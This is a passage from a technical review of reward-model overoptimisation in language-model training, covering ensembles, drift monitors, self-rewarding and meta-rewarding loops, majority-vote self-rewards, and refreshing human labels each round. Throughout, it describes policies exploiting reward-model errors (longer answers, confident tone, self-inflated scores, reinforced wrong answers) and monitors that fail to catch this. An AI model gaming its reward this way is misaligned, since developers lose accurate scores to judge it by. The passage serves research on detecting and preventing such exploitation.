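A more valuable safeguard would be a reward model that learns from checkable tasks and then judges other tasks better. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K2, a large open-weight model. Its 2025 technical report describes a critic that compares the model's answers on open-ended tasks. Training keeps refining this critic on tasks with verifiable results, with the aim of grounding its more subjective judgements in objective results. This may make the critic's judgements more careful, but it can't teach the critic a preference that the checkable tasks never involve. A correct sum, for example, contains no information about whether advice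 is tactful or a summary leaves out what matters.

### Limiting the policy

If developers can't repair the reward model, they can use a KL penalty with a fixed reference model to limit how much the policy changes. Experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues suggest that this penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. The off-policy study tested a range of penalty strengths with a frozen reward model. Tuning the strength helped, but no setting performed as well as the full method.

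Early stopping has the same limitation. Gao's curves suggest that stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late, but the best stopping point is hard to locate because it depends on the reward model and its training data.

Wang and colleagues review several warning signs that a developer can calculate without labels. When a policy exploits the reward model, its answers can become outliers in the reward model's internal representation. Activity in the policy's final layer can also fall sharply, which suggests that the policy is ignoring the prompt and repeating a template that scores well. But the developer still has to decide how large a change should stop training, which requires earlier runs in which someone measured when quality fell.

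Another option is to limit the reward. In the three-answer example, capping every score at 1 would make A and C tie. Further rounds would then remove B without favouring C over A, and the true reward would approach 0.90 instead of turning negative. The cap would do harm if some good answers deserved a score of 1.5, because the policy could no longer learn to prefer them. A smooth limit keeps the order of the scores, so it would still wrongly rank C above A. With a logistic function, C would overtake A in round 40 instead of round 7.

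### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses their average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. An answer that exploits one member's error may not fool the others. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of m members has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Adding members shrinks only the second term. The table shows the effect on the earlier best-of-eight calculation, in which quality and error varied equally.

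| Reward model | Gain in true quality | Gain from error |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Five models, independent errors | 1.30 | 0.26 |
| Five models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. If the labellers preferred longer answers, every model in an ensemble can learn that preference, and taking the lowest score won't remove it. When errors are correlated, five models provide most of the possible benefit.

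In experiments with a single round of policy training, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*). Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Helping or Herding?*, but their policies still exploited errors that all the members shared. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because their errors were less alike. Neither study shows how long the protection lasts over repeated rounds. The same limit applies to ensembles that combine reward models from successive rounds of human labelling, or several policies that judge their own answers.

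### Monitoring which qualities the policy is pursuing

A single score can't show why it is rising. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use a frozen preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. They describe these as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. Training puts the three on the same scale before combining them, so none can dominate just because its numbers are larger.

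Their monitor tracks how much the policy's answers to a prompt vary along each dimension. If α is a dimension's share of the total variance, the monitor calculates

D = Σ α_now × ln(α_now / α_start)

They call D "drift", but it measures how much the dimensions' shares of the variance change, not a growing gap between the policy and what people prefer. If each dimension starts with a third of the variance, D is 0.15 when one dimension reaches 60% and 0.28 when it reaches 70%. When D exceeds 0.2, a controller reduces the weight of the dimension whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty. If one dimension reached 70%, the controller's first adjustment would cut that dimension's weight from 1 to 0.56 and raise each of the others to 1.22.

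Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for five passes over the prompts, with and without the controller. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B preference model, no controller | 49.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| 8B preference model, controller | 49.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
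| 2B preference model, no controller | 45.4 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 |
| 2B preference model, controller | 45.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 50.2 |

The controller prevented a large decline in long runs. With the larger preference model, it added little over stopping at the right time. The best score was 56.8% with the controller and 55.9% without it. With the smaller preference model, the difference was 2.5 points. The controller mainly helps because a developer no longer has to find the best stopping point, which is hard without labels.

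It's less clear that the monitor detects exploitation in time. Without the controller, the win rate with the larger preference model had already dropped by three points in the third pass, when D was 0.11, well below the 0.2 trigger. D may have crossed the trigger earlier and fallen back, but Umer and colleagues report only its value at the end of the pass. The threshold also needs tuning. At 0.05, the controller interfered with useful learning, and the win rate after three passes was 52.4%, slightly worse than with no controller. They chose 0.2 by comparing thresholds on the same benchmark that measured success, so the choice relied on an outside judge.

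The monitor can detect only an imbalance among the dimensions the preference model has learned. If a confident tone raised the scores on all three dimensions, a policy could become more confident without changing their shares, and D would stay near zero.

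## What happens when a model judges its own answers?

In self-rewarding training, one language model writes answers, scores them and then trains on its own ranking. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model, but each training update also changes the model that labels the data.

### The original design

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short assessment and a score out of five. A language model wrote the assessments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

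Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores each answer three times, awarding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Ties produce no pair.
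5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the updated policy writes and judges the next batch.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

| Measure | After human data | After one self-labelled round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
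| Judge's agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but answers also became 2.3 times as long, and this version of the benchmark doesn't correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers themselves, without knowing which model had written them. On 50 prompts, each later version had a larger advantage over a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers. This result is useful because human comparisons across self-labelled rounds are rare, but the sample was small and the raters were the researchers. The loop also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when each round should stop.

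The judge improved even though the self-labelled pairs contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as the model got better at following instructions in general, it also got better at following instructions to judge. Most of the judge's skill still came from people. Its agreement with human rankings started at 65.1%, rose 13.6 points after training on judging examples, and rose another 3.0 points over the two self-labelled rounds.

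Performance on mathematics got slightly worse, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly there. Smaller models have a more basic problem with scoring their answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in *Just Say What You Want*, and the model gave more than 80% of its answers 4 out of 5. If scores were independent, all four answers to a prompt would get a 4 about 41% of the time, leaving no better and worse answer to train on. Xu and colleagues instead asked the model for one answer worth 10 out of 10 and another worth less, and labelled the first as better without judging either.

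### Why the judge's errors move

With a frozen reward model and a moving reference model, t rounds multiply an answer's starting probability by exp(t × r/β), before rescaling. When the policy is the judge, each round has its own scores, and the multiplier becomes

exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t)/β)

If training makes the judge more accurate, later rounds can correct earlier mistakes that a frozen reward model would keep repeating. But if training further raises the judge's scores for answers it already overrates, those answers overtake better ones sooner. In the three-answer example, the reward model scores the bad answer C half a point above the good answer A, and C overtakes A in round 7. If that gap widened by another half point each round, C would overtake A in round 4.

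Checking the labeller also becomes harder, because a test of a self-judging policy describes only the version tested.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training a model on its own judgements or output can strengthen its biases. Language models tend to favour their own output, and in one study self-rewarding training increased this preference. In another, political bias grew over repeated cycles of training on a model's own output, even when the researchers controlled for the general loss of quality that such training can cause.

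### Training the judge as well

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trained the policy to write better answers but left its judging to improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trained the judging directly, again without new human labels. In a third role, as meta-judge, the policy compares two of its own written judgements of an answer and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers.

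The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on human-ranked judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. To limit length, the researchers chose the shortest answer with a score near the top and rejected the longest with a score near the bottom. They compared the method with ordinary self-rewarding training that used the same kind of length control.

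| Round | Self-rewarding, win rate (%) | Meta-Rewarding, win rate (%) | Meta-Rewarding, answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 2,003 |

The win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. Answers hardly got longer, so a self-judging loop can avoid length explosion. The evidence that judge training caused the extra gain is weaker. The researchers trained the Meta-Rewarding judge only in rounds 1 and 2. The two methods were within a point of each other after round 3, and most of the final gap appeared in round 4, when neither method was training its judge.

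They stopped because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. When two judgements gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices teaches the judge to give higher scores. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. This increase came entirely from the judge, because the answers it scored were from the original, unchanged Llama model.

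Training produced little lasting improvement in the judge's accuracy. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 56.0% before training to 57.4% after four rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last through the later rounds.

A separate reward model isn't automatically better, however. When the researchers let a 34-billion-parameter reward model choose the pairs, the win rate after one round was 24.6%, slightly below the starting point. They suspect the reward model favoured long answers.

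### Scoring answers by the policy's own probabilities

A policy trained with DPO can also label answers with its implicit reward, without writing a judgement. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ranks the policy's new answers by this reward, corrected for length, and runs DPO again on the best and worst.

In the ideal case, the new labels contain nothing new. Suppose that the first round of DPO changed the policy from π₀ to π₁. The implicit reward is β ln(π₁/π₀). If π₁ becomes the reference model and the next round optimises this reward exactly, the result is

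π₂ ∝ π₁ × (π₁/π₀)

The second round therefore repeats the first round's change. If the first round doubled an answer's probability, the second doubles it again before rescaling, whether or not people like the answer. Any correction has to come from how the policy generalises to new answers.

The implicit reward learned by DPO tends to generalise worse than an explicit reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two after training on the same preferences. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five kinds of unfamiliar data the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at worst. Lin and colleagues conclude that repeated DPO should use an explicit reward model.

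### Three measures of a self-confirming loop

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how self-assigned rewards go wrong in mathematics, where they could check every reward against the correct answer. In the simplest methods they tested, the policy answers a question several times and each answer earns a reward for matching the others. Under majority voting, the most common answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. A softer rule gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the samples.

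Tan and colleagues define three measures:

- **Size of error:** the average gap between the reward given and the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- **Coupling:** 1 minus the average gap between the reward given and the reward that the policy's own samples would produce. A value of 1 means that the policy fully determines its own reward.
- **Skew:** total under-reward divided by total over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would give. That ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. A negative value means that over-reward is more common than random errors would make it.

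Suppose a policy answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer seven times and the correct answer three times. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to the seven wrong samples and 0 to the three correct ones. Every reward is wrong, so the size of error is 1, made up of 0.7 over-reward and 0.3 under-reward. Coupling is also 1, because the policy's own votes determined the rewards.

The skew for this question is 0.3/0.7 − 0.3/0.7, or zero, because reversing every label affects correct and wrong answers equally. A bias becomes visible when the policy also answers questions it usually gets right. Suppose that seven of ten samples are correct on a second question. Majority voting labels those seven 1 and the three wrong samples 0, so it makes no errors. Across both questions, half of the samples are correct, so random errors would give a ratio of 1. The actual ratio is still 0.3/0.7,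 or 0.43, so the skew is −0.57.

Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided. Tan and colleagues use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. On the first question, each wrong sample gets +0.65 and each correct sample gets −1.53.

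The softer rule doesn't help in this case. It gives the wrong samples 0.7 and the correct ones 0.3, which cuts the size of the error from 1 to 0.7, but GRPO's rescaling turns these rewards into the same +0.65 and −1.53. The two rules can differ when there are at least three distinct answers. Tan and colleagues prove that the softer rule then has a smaller error if the correct answer is the second most common.

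### Over-reward does more damage

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with deliberately corrupted rewards. Larger errors slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. For the same total error, the policy ended up worse when more of the error was over-reward. Stronger coupling helped on questions where the majority answer was right and hurt where it was wrong. Errors tied to the policy's own predictions did substantially more damage than the same amount of unrelated error.

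In a second experiment, they trained with majority voting but used the answer key to correct some of the rewards:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped as much as correcting every under-reward. Part of the difference may arise because majority voting can produce more over-rewards than under-rewards, as in the 70% example. The first experiment avoids this problem by holding the total error constant, and its results also suggest that over-rewards do more harm. Egashira and colleagues also found that wrongly accepted answers did the most damage when the checker was separate from the policy.

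### Replacing one policy with several

Tan and colleagues then tried to weaken the loop with an ensemble of policies. Their main version trains two copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on different questions. Each copy writes eight answers to a question, and the pooled answers determine the rewards. The method relies more on the majority vote when agreement is strong. When agreement is weak, it gives more weight to minority answers and trains on fewer majority answers. Finally, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

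The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Accuracy (%) | At least one correct answer in eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Policy judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble of policies | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

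The ensemble beat the best earlier self-rewarding method by 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) and came within 1.4 points (3.6%) of training on correct answers. The method closest to Yuan and colleagues' design, in which the policy judges its own answers, cut accuracy to roughly half its starting level.

The last column shows that every self-rewarding method in the table made the policy less likely to produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts than it was before training. Average accuracy does not show this decline. The policies became more consistent, but they stopped producing correct answers to some questions they had previously been able to answer.

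The ensemble also fell well short of training on correct answers on the arithmetic problems, where its best version, with four policies, reached 71.5% compared with 93.2%. Like an ensemble of separate reward models, it can't remove errors that its members share, and its policies all start from the same model. When the pooled majority was wrong, about half of the reward in the selected training samples was still wrong.

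All of this evidence comes from questions with answers that a program or another model can check. Tan and colleagues also tested the method on questions from many academic subjects, but those had reference answers too. The ensemble scored 55.1%, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier method and 56.4% for training on correct answers. Two good replies to a request for advice may have almost no words in common, so it isn't clear how voting would work for such requests.

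### What the convergence theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic analysis, proving that repeated self-rewarding makes a policy confident in its most likely answers. The proof assumes that the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and that each round's policy becomes the next reference model.

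The theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs each, that share is, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at most

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The margin γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between the most likely answer and the second most likely. κ₀ is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy assigns to its most likely answer. A large κ₀ means that the starting policy tends to assign low probability even to its most likely answers.

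The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as T grows, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. But extra rounds can at most halve the bound. By definition, c also covers the starting policy, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c and the second term can't be larger than the first. A very unsure starting policy also still weakens the bound through c.

The proof also assumes that the available policies include the exact solution, that c and γ are positive, and that the KL penalty is weak, with β at most roughly 1/√n. Fu and colleagues extend the result to a simple model that weights a fixed set of features, but not to the transformer networks that language models use.

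The theorem doesn't cover a systematically biased judge. It has no judge separate from the policy's probabilities, so it can't represent one that overrates length or flattery. Nor does correctness appear in it: the "optimal" answer is whichever one the policy already finds most probable. An exact round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, a wrong answer that starts at 70% against a correct answer at 30% changes as follows:

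| Round | Wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 84 | 16 |
| 2 | 97 | 3 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

This is a success by the theorem's standard. A weaker penalty makes it happen faster. With β = 0.01, a single exact round would leave the correct answer with a probability below one in 10³⁷. Exact updates never change which answer ranks first, although Fu and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting and as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

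The same formula shows why self-rewarding can still raise accuracy. If the policy starts with a 70% chance of giving the correct answer to a question, training moves that chance towards 100%. Accuracy rises on questions where the policy's most likely answer is right and falls on the others, so exact training would bring average accuracy to the share of questions on which its most likely answer was right at the start. To exceed that share, the policy would have to generalise from some questions to others.

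### Adding preference data from outside

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a single model on both outside information and its own scores. On mathematics and code, a program checks the model's answers. On existing preference data, the model ranks several answers and earns a reward for matching the recorded ranking. On open-ended prompts, it writes eight answers and scores them itself. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge before its own scores affect training.

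This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.6% to 44.8%. Training with a separate, frozen reward model instead led to a score of 42.2% when the reward model wrote its scores as text, and 36.4% when it produced a single number. Letting the judge change therefore helped in this experiment, but the judge kept training on recorded preferences throughout.

Lu and colleagues also tested what happened to the model's judging when they removed the preference data:

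| Training data | RewardBench average (%) | Hard chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 46.6 |
| Checked problems and self-scored prompts | 62.4 | 48.9 |
| Preferences and self-scored prompts | 84.7 | 71.7 |
| Preferences and checked problems | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Preferences only (separate reward model) | 83.6 | 63.8 |

Training on checked problems without preference data improved the model's judging by only about five points, and its accuracy on hard chat pairs remained slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding checked problems to preference data did help.

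This result comes from a single run on one base model. Lu and colleagues report how well that model judged answers, but not how good its own answers were. A model that had already learned to follow instructions might do better. They conclude that human preference data appears essential at the start, but their recorded rankings came from both people and AI models. The experiment supports the view that training needs preferences from outside the loop, but it doesn't show that people had to supply them.

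## How much does it help to collect new human labels each round?

Collecting new labels on the current policy's answers improves training, though it doesn't prevent every failure. In one simulation, it cut the number of labels needed to a tenth. Most of the controlled experiments used simulated labellers instead of people.

### The practice that closed loops replace

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic refreshed its human labels about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained a new reward model on the combined data, trained a new policy against that reward model and gave the policy to the crowdworkers.

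Bai and colleagues did this because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other did. Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of labelled answers good enough to earn high scores, and the newest policy was the best source of such answers. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team kept several versions of the policy in use at once.

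They then ran a controlled test in which people both labelled the data and judged the results. One 52-billion-parameter policy was trained on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other was trained on the same number, split evenly among those early answers, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the weekly refreshed policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Labelling newer answers therefore made the data more useful, even though the number of labels stayed the same. But the test compared only two training runs, and the second dataset was also more varied.

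Meta followed a similar schedule for its chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of human comparisons, more than 1.4 million in total, and five successive versions of the policy. Meta collected labels on the latest policy's answers before each new round of training because, according to the paper, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers unlike those it was trained on.

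Labels become harder to learn from as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early answers but only 67% of those between answers from the refreshed policies. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the labeller found one answer significantly better, and on 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible. People also agree with one another less often on close pairs.

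Some developers still collect new human labels each round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. The developers used new annotator rankings and user data in developing successive versions. In week-long tests on live users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. The tests compared whole versions, so they can't show how much the new labels contributed. Engagement is also a questionable measure of what people want, as the GPT-4o episode suggests.

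The drawback is cost. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated human labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming.

### Four rounds with simulated people

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed study of overoptimisation when new human labels are collected each round, but they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every set-up with eight random seeds, more than most studies in this field use.

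The KL penalty was extremely weak, with β at 0.0001. Even at a KL divergence of 200, eight times what Anthropic's policy reached, it reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The experiment therefore tests whether new labels can control overoptimisation when almost nothing else does.

A developer who collects labels in rounds has to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the options for three such decisions:

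| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels train the new reward model? | The latest round's; an equally large sample from all rounds; all labels pooled | Pooling was best |
| Which reward does the policy maximise? | The latest reward model's; the average or lowest score from all rounds' models; the score from a model with averaged weights | Little difference with the small reward models |
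| Where does the policy start? | The original model; the previous round's policy; a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

When labels were pooled across rounds and each round started fresh, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, regardless of which labels the reward model was trained on. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

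Pooling helps partly because it provides more data. By round 4, the pooled reward model had learned from 4,000 comparisons, while one trained only on the latest round had learned from 1,000. A better test of whether newer labels help is to compare the first round with the fourth-round version that used only the latest labels. Both reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons and both policies started from the original model, but only the first-round policy's gold score collapsed. Labels on a more recent policy's answers evidently made the reward model harder to exploit.

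Reaching that fourth round still took 3,000 earlier labels. Wolf and colleagues didn't test having the gold model label 4,000 pairs of the original model's answers at the start, so their results can't show how much a developer gains by spreading a fixed labelling budget over several rounds. Anthropic's test comes closer to showing this because it held the number of comparisons constant.

Using larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, changed one result. By round 4, combining the scores of all the rounds' reward models worked almost as well as pooling the labels. Pooling is still simpler because training the policy then requires only one reward model.

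### Why it is hard to recover an overoptimised policy

The policy each round started from mattered because new labels correct the reward model but not the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training overoptimised again in round 2, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4, even though the reward model was learning from new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. A policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer rarely produces a better one for the reward model to score higher.

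Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies worked better. Quality improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but discards whatever the policy had learned. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending could match restarting after more rounds, especially with a larger reward model.

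Anthropic also trained a new policy in each cycle, and some developers take the same precaution with other kinds of training. The computer-operating model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) starts every round of supervised training from the same checkpoint. Improvements reach the next version through better training examples, and drift in the previous version's parameters doesn't carry over.

Starting afresh each round doesn't remove overoptimisation entirely, because the policy keeps changing after people have labelled its answers. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of scores from the proxy and gold models in each round. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of answers in the latest labels, then diverged again once it moved beyond them.

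Repeated rounds are also not guaranteed to settle down. They would settle if the reward model reached a stable point, where optimising a policy against it and retraining it on that policy's answers produced the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that training with PPO generally violates this condition. In the exact solution with β at 0.0001, raising one answer's score by 0.001 would make it about 22,000 times as probable relative to the others.

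### Refreshing the labels after every batch

Weekly batches are a compromise between freshness and convenience. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured the effect of more frequent updates. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt.

These labels were simulated too. They came from a reward model that was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, the simulator calculated a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and sampled the label from it, so the labels were noisy, as people's are. The same simulator judged the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts, so a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would have counted as improved.

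Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of spending the labels:

| Version | Whose answers receive labels | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's | Every 25,600 labels, with a new reward model and policy trained on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy's | Slightly, after every 64 labels |
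| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy's, in the pairs expected to be most informative | Slightly, after every 64 labels |

The periodic version uses the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which pools the labels and restarts both models. Shorter periods improve the results, but each extra period requires training both models again. Online updates avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models.

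The uncertainty-guided version adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which can give a different score. The policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, and the simulator compares the two for which the networks' predictions of the outcome vary most. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair before training was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which express the same judgement. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

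All three versions that refreshed their answers did much better than the offline one. The uncertainty-guided version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues saved the offline policy at regular intervals and used the simulator to pick the best version, so the gap wasn't caused by leaving it to overoptimise.

The tenfold saving comes from both fresh answers and a better choice of pairs, so it overstates what fresh answers would achieve alone. It also depends on getting labels quickly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 consecutive batches. If people needed an hour for each batch, labelling would take 13 days of continuous work, and the training hardware would sit idle for most of that time.

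Even here, the reward model provides the training signal for every pair the policy trains on, including those the simulator has labelled. The online version trains the policy on about 256 pairs for every 64 the simulator labels. The simulator's choices update the reward model, and frequent labels keep it accurate on current answers. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, were not competitive.

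### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion, a thousandfold saving. No experiment came close to this scale. The projection fits a curve to each method's win rate over the starting policy:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. A larger b means that extra labels improve the policy faster. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at 1 million together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided version as for the offline one.

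The saving is very sensitive to that ratio. If the ratio were 1.8 instead of 2.2, and the saving at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the saving at 1 million would be about 230-fold. The estimate for 1 million labels also assumes that the offline curve holds for a dataset 5,000 times as large as any they used. Only the tenfold saving was measured, and it too comes from simulated choices.

### Collapse despite fresh labels

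The same experiments show that training can fail even with a constant supply of new labels. Asghari and colleagues found that policies trained with earlier online methods improved for several batches and then got sharply worse. Reverting to an earlier version of the policy avoided the decline, and a lower learning rate delayed it, but both gave worse results than the method they eventually adopted.

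The solution was a small change to the training signal. For an answer Y compared with another answer Y′, the original signal was

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½

where the reward model estimates the probability. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Training uses each pair in both orders. If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, Y gets a signal of +0.2 and Y′ gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every signal. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the two signals become +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

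They don't explain why it works. One possible reason is that the original signals always cancel out, so training pushes one of the policy's answers down as hard as it pushes the other up. Some of the probability taken from the worse answer may go to an answer outside the pair, as in the toy case from Rafailov and colleagues, and that answer could be worse than both. A positive constant favours the answers the policy sampled over those it didn't.

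The KL penalty may not have helped much either. Its reference model was a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters, so the reference moved with the policy and the penalty did little to prevent gradual drift.

Whatever the mechanism, new labels can't correct an update rule that damages the policy even when the reward model is up to date.

### Fresh labels on uninformative pairs

Newly collected labels can also miss the comparison that matters. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a method that explores answers whose quality is uncertain. In the paper's example, a prompt has one good answer, worth 1 point, and two bad answers, each worth 0. The estimate of how the bad answers compare with the good one is uncertain, so the method makes the policy produce the bad answers more often to reduce that uncertainty.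 But it also draws both answers in each comparison from that policy, so people end up comparing one bad answer with the other, and their labels provide no information about the good answer.

Li and Yan show that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays at least half a point short of the best achievable result for up to exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the method allows for. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds of new labels.

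Always comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model doesn't help if the reference model is poor, because the policy's answer nearly always wins and the label is again uninformative. Li and Yan instead take one answer from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy. They prove that the total loss then no longer depends exponentially on quantities such as r_max/β. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, a far simpler setting than language modeling. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, sampling the two answers from different versions of its model, but its aim was to make the answers more varied.

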